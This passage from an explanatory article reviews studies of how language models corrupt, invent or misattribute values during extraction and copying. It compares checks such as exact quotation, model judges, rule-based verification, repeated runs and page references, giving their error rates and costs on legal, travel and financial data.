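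The experts also listed the citations relevant to each issue. Even after the check, only about 73% of the model's citations were on their lists. Most of the others appear in the judgment but don't help resolve the issue the model attached them to. Searching the text can't detect these misattributions. The model's explanations of why the judge cited a source were right about 80% of the time.

Processing the whole collection cost about $1,150, or a third of a cent per judgment, not counting the experts' time. The same number of tokens would have cost roughly $17,000 to $22,000 at the prices Piccioli and colleagues give for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The citation check is practical at this scale because it needs no language model.

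### Flight data that changes in transit

Values can also change when the model doesn't have to find them. Hoang (2026), in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, studied a commercial travel agent program that retrieves flights as structured records. The program delivered the results of 50 queries by four methods each, for a total of 200 trials. In three methods, the model rewrote the records as a formatted table, as JSON, or as JSON with an enforced schema. In the fourth, ordinary code sent the records directly to the user's screen.

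| Who writes the values | Format | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Formatted table, JSON or enforced schema | 11–13% in each |
| Ordinary code | Original records | 0% |

The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. Enforcing a schema did not noticeably improve average accuracy. On the largest results, it let the model finish but took 1.5 times as long. The other two formats lost rows or dropped the connection on those results. Sending the records by code was 3.8 times faster than having the model write a table.

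Because the scoring gives zero to any table with the wrong number of rows, the 11–13% isn't the share of values that were wrong. Six incomplete tables out of 50 would produce a rate of 12% even if every value in the others was correct.

*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), a follow-up with longer conversations, shows how much table size matters. It compares two versions of the program on requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash selects the matching flights and rewrites the table. In the other, the model translates the request into a filter, which ordinary software applies to the stored records. The first version got 45.7% of 339 requests completely right and the second 92.3%.

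Hoang also varied the number of rows while keeping the request the same. The first version's success rate fell from 83% with 5 rows to 6% with 100, while the software-based version was right in all 93 runs. Beyond 100 rows, a correct answer cost $2.53 with the first version and about a cent with the software-based one. Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the first version's overall success rate to 72%, but each request cost five times as much.

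This comparison combines copying with filtering, so not all the errors come from copying. In the software-based version, if the model mistranslates a request, the user sees real flights that don't match it.

To extract a value from a document, the model could return the value's position, such as a table cell, and software would copy the contents. This would prevent the model from altering digits, but the model could still choose the wrong cell.

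### What each check can catch

Most extraction systems let the model write the values and check them afterwards. The table compares the errors that different checks catch.

| Check | Invented value | Real value in the wrong field | Omitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | No | No | Only if the field can't be null |
| Exact quotation | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Second model as judge | Often | Sometimes | Only if it also checks nulls |
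| Agreement between runs | If the inventions differ | If the mistakes differ | If one run finds the value |
| Tracing to a page | Yes, if someone looks | Yes, if they read the labels | No |

Quotations and page references accompany only the values that a model returns, so neither helps with a field it has wrongly left empty.

### A genuine quotation for the wrong column

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested quotation checks on 1,000 questions about US companies' financial filings, using ten open-weight models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. For each question, the models received three pages and had to return the value, its scale (such as millions), the page number and a quotation of the line containing the value. Software then checked whether the quotation appeared word for word on the cited page and contained the value.

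One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives in the first nine months of 2025. Qwen3.5 9B quoted this line:

"Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145"

The model returned −2,874 million instead of the correct figure, 3,145 million. The answer passed every check because the quotation was genuine and came from the right row. The quoted line doesn't include the column headings, which show what each number refers to.

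Depending on the model, between 36 and 151 of the 1,000 answers passed the check with a wrong value. Across all ten models, 57% of these errors had the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions. Another 30% came from the wrong column or period on the right line, and 13% were for the wrong item.

The test also included 125 questions whose answers were not on the pages. Across the ten models, 73 of the 1,250 responses to these questions gave a number that passed the check. Since the number had to occur in a genuine quotation, the models had taken it from text on the page that did not answer the question.

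When an answer failed, Nandula told the model which check it had failed and let it try again. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. Microsoft's Phi-4 retried 177 answers, and 16 of them became wrong answers with acceptable quotations. A model can pass the check by quoting a line that contains its wrong number.

Extended reasoning reduced these errors in all five ranked models that offer it, but used 8 to 67 times as many tokens. Nandula suggests requiring the evidence to include the column heading and the statement of units. That would directly address the two most common errors, although the page has no statement of units for 30 of the questions.

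### A second model as judge

A second model could in principle read the headings and notice that a number comes from the wrong column. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models detect hallucinated answers about financial filings. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe how the benchmark was built in *Beyond Binary Detection*. It starts with passages of about 500 tokens from four kinds of US filing. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a faithful and a hallucinated answer to each question, and human experts checked some of them. Ji and colleagues then surrounded each passage with other text from real filings to create contexts of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end.

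Thrift (2026), in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, an article on a bookkeeping website, gives these results for the original short passages:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.916 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 0.882 |
| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Slightly better than guessing |

Llama's score is hard to interpret because the same model wrote the answers. All the models did worse as the context grew, and their performance also depended on where the evidence appeared. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on similar data substantially improved its detection.

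Some of these scores may reflect answer length, an unintended clue. Chen and colleagues found that hallucinated answers in PHANTOM average 77 words and faithful ones 35. No hallucinated answer has fewer than 28 words, while at least half of the faithful answers have 25 or fewer. A program that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would achieve an F1 of at least 0.80 on the full set without reading a filing. A fine-tuned model could also have learned to use length, so its improvement may not carry over to extracted values, which are all short.

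Chen and colleagues then generated new hallucinations of nine types. The detector they tested missed 7% of altered numbers and 18% of altered names, but 47% of hallucinations in PHANTOM's original style. An improved version reached 95.6% accuracy, but it is instructed to compare each answer with the correct one, which a company extracting new data doesn't have.

Their detector's miss rate stayed between 19% and 24% regardless of context length, which doesn't fit PHANTOM's overall result. Results from other studies are mostly consistent with PHANTOM's. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models generally checked claims less accurately with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of context than with 2,000. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), the F1 for finding errors in financial documents was 58% to 60% on short research reports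 and under 10% on bond prospectuses, though these documents differ in more than length.

A model judge can also fail because of the evidence it is given. Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) found in *FinReflectKG -- HalluBench* that the best detectors, including model judges, had an F1 of 0.82 to 0.86 on answers about company filings. When they added irrelevant or faulty structured facts to the evidence, most methods did much worse.

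Fixed rules can check answers more accurately than a model judge where reliable structured data exists. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to identify the numbers, periods and units behind a financial answer, then ordinary software to check them. The software accepts or rejects the answer, or abstains if it lacks evidence. On one benchmark, where it could compare answers with the tagged figures that companies file with the US regulator, it was right 97% of the time when it made a decision, compared with 58% for a model judge. Its advantage in precision was smaller when the only evidence was a passage and a table, which is closer to an ordinary invoice.

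### Repeated runs and page references

Running an extraction twice can reveal guesses, as the consistency check on SimpleQA did, but only if the guesses vary. Suppose a model returns null for a blank purchase-order field 60% of the time and invents "PO-4471" the other 40%. Two independent runs will disagree in 48% of cases, both return null in 36%, and both return "PO-4471" in 16%. When the runs agree, the value is therefore invented in 16/52, or 31%, of cases. If the model made up a different number each time, the two runs would never agree on an invented value.

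Repeated runs at a temperature of 0 will usually agree even when the answer is wrong, as will runs of a model that consistently reads the wrong column. In a student project, *Risk-Adjusted Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, disagreement between runs was the strongest warning sign of hallucination on PHANTOM, but that is weak evidence for extraction.

A page reference makes checking faster because a person or a second model can read one page instead of the whole filing. It also helps with small judge models that can't process a long document and, as *Fast and Faithful* (2026) points out, may never see the clause that determines whether a claim is true. But a single page can leave out necessary information, such as a definition or a statement of units. A page number also doesn't prove that an answer is right, since all the wrong answers that passed Nandula's checks cited a page containing the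 quoted line.

### Correct values that the checks reject

The citation check deleted 7 of the 233 valid references, or 3%. On the benchmark with official filings, FinVerify made 596 decisions with 97% accuracy and accepted only one incorrect answer. This implies that it rejected about 17 correct answers, or 3% to 4% of those it decided on. It also abstained on others. Guan and colleagues report that the model judge tended to reject correct answers on all five of their benchmarks. Checking consistency across repeated runs can discard an even larger share of correct answers. On SimpleQA, this check discarded about one in seven of Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers.

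Whether it is worth losing some valid citations to remove invented ones depends on how often the model invents them. In the Italian judgments, the check removed about four hallucinated citations for every valid one. If a better model invented only 10 of 1,000 citations, a check with the same error rates would remove about 9 invented citations and 30 valid ones. Having a person look up those 39 citations would then make more sense than deleting them.
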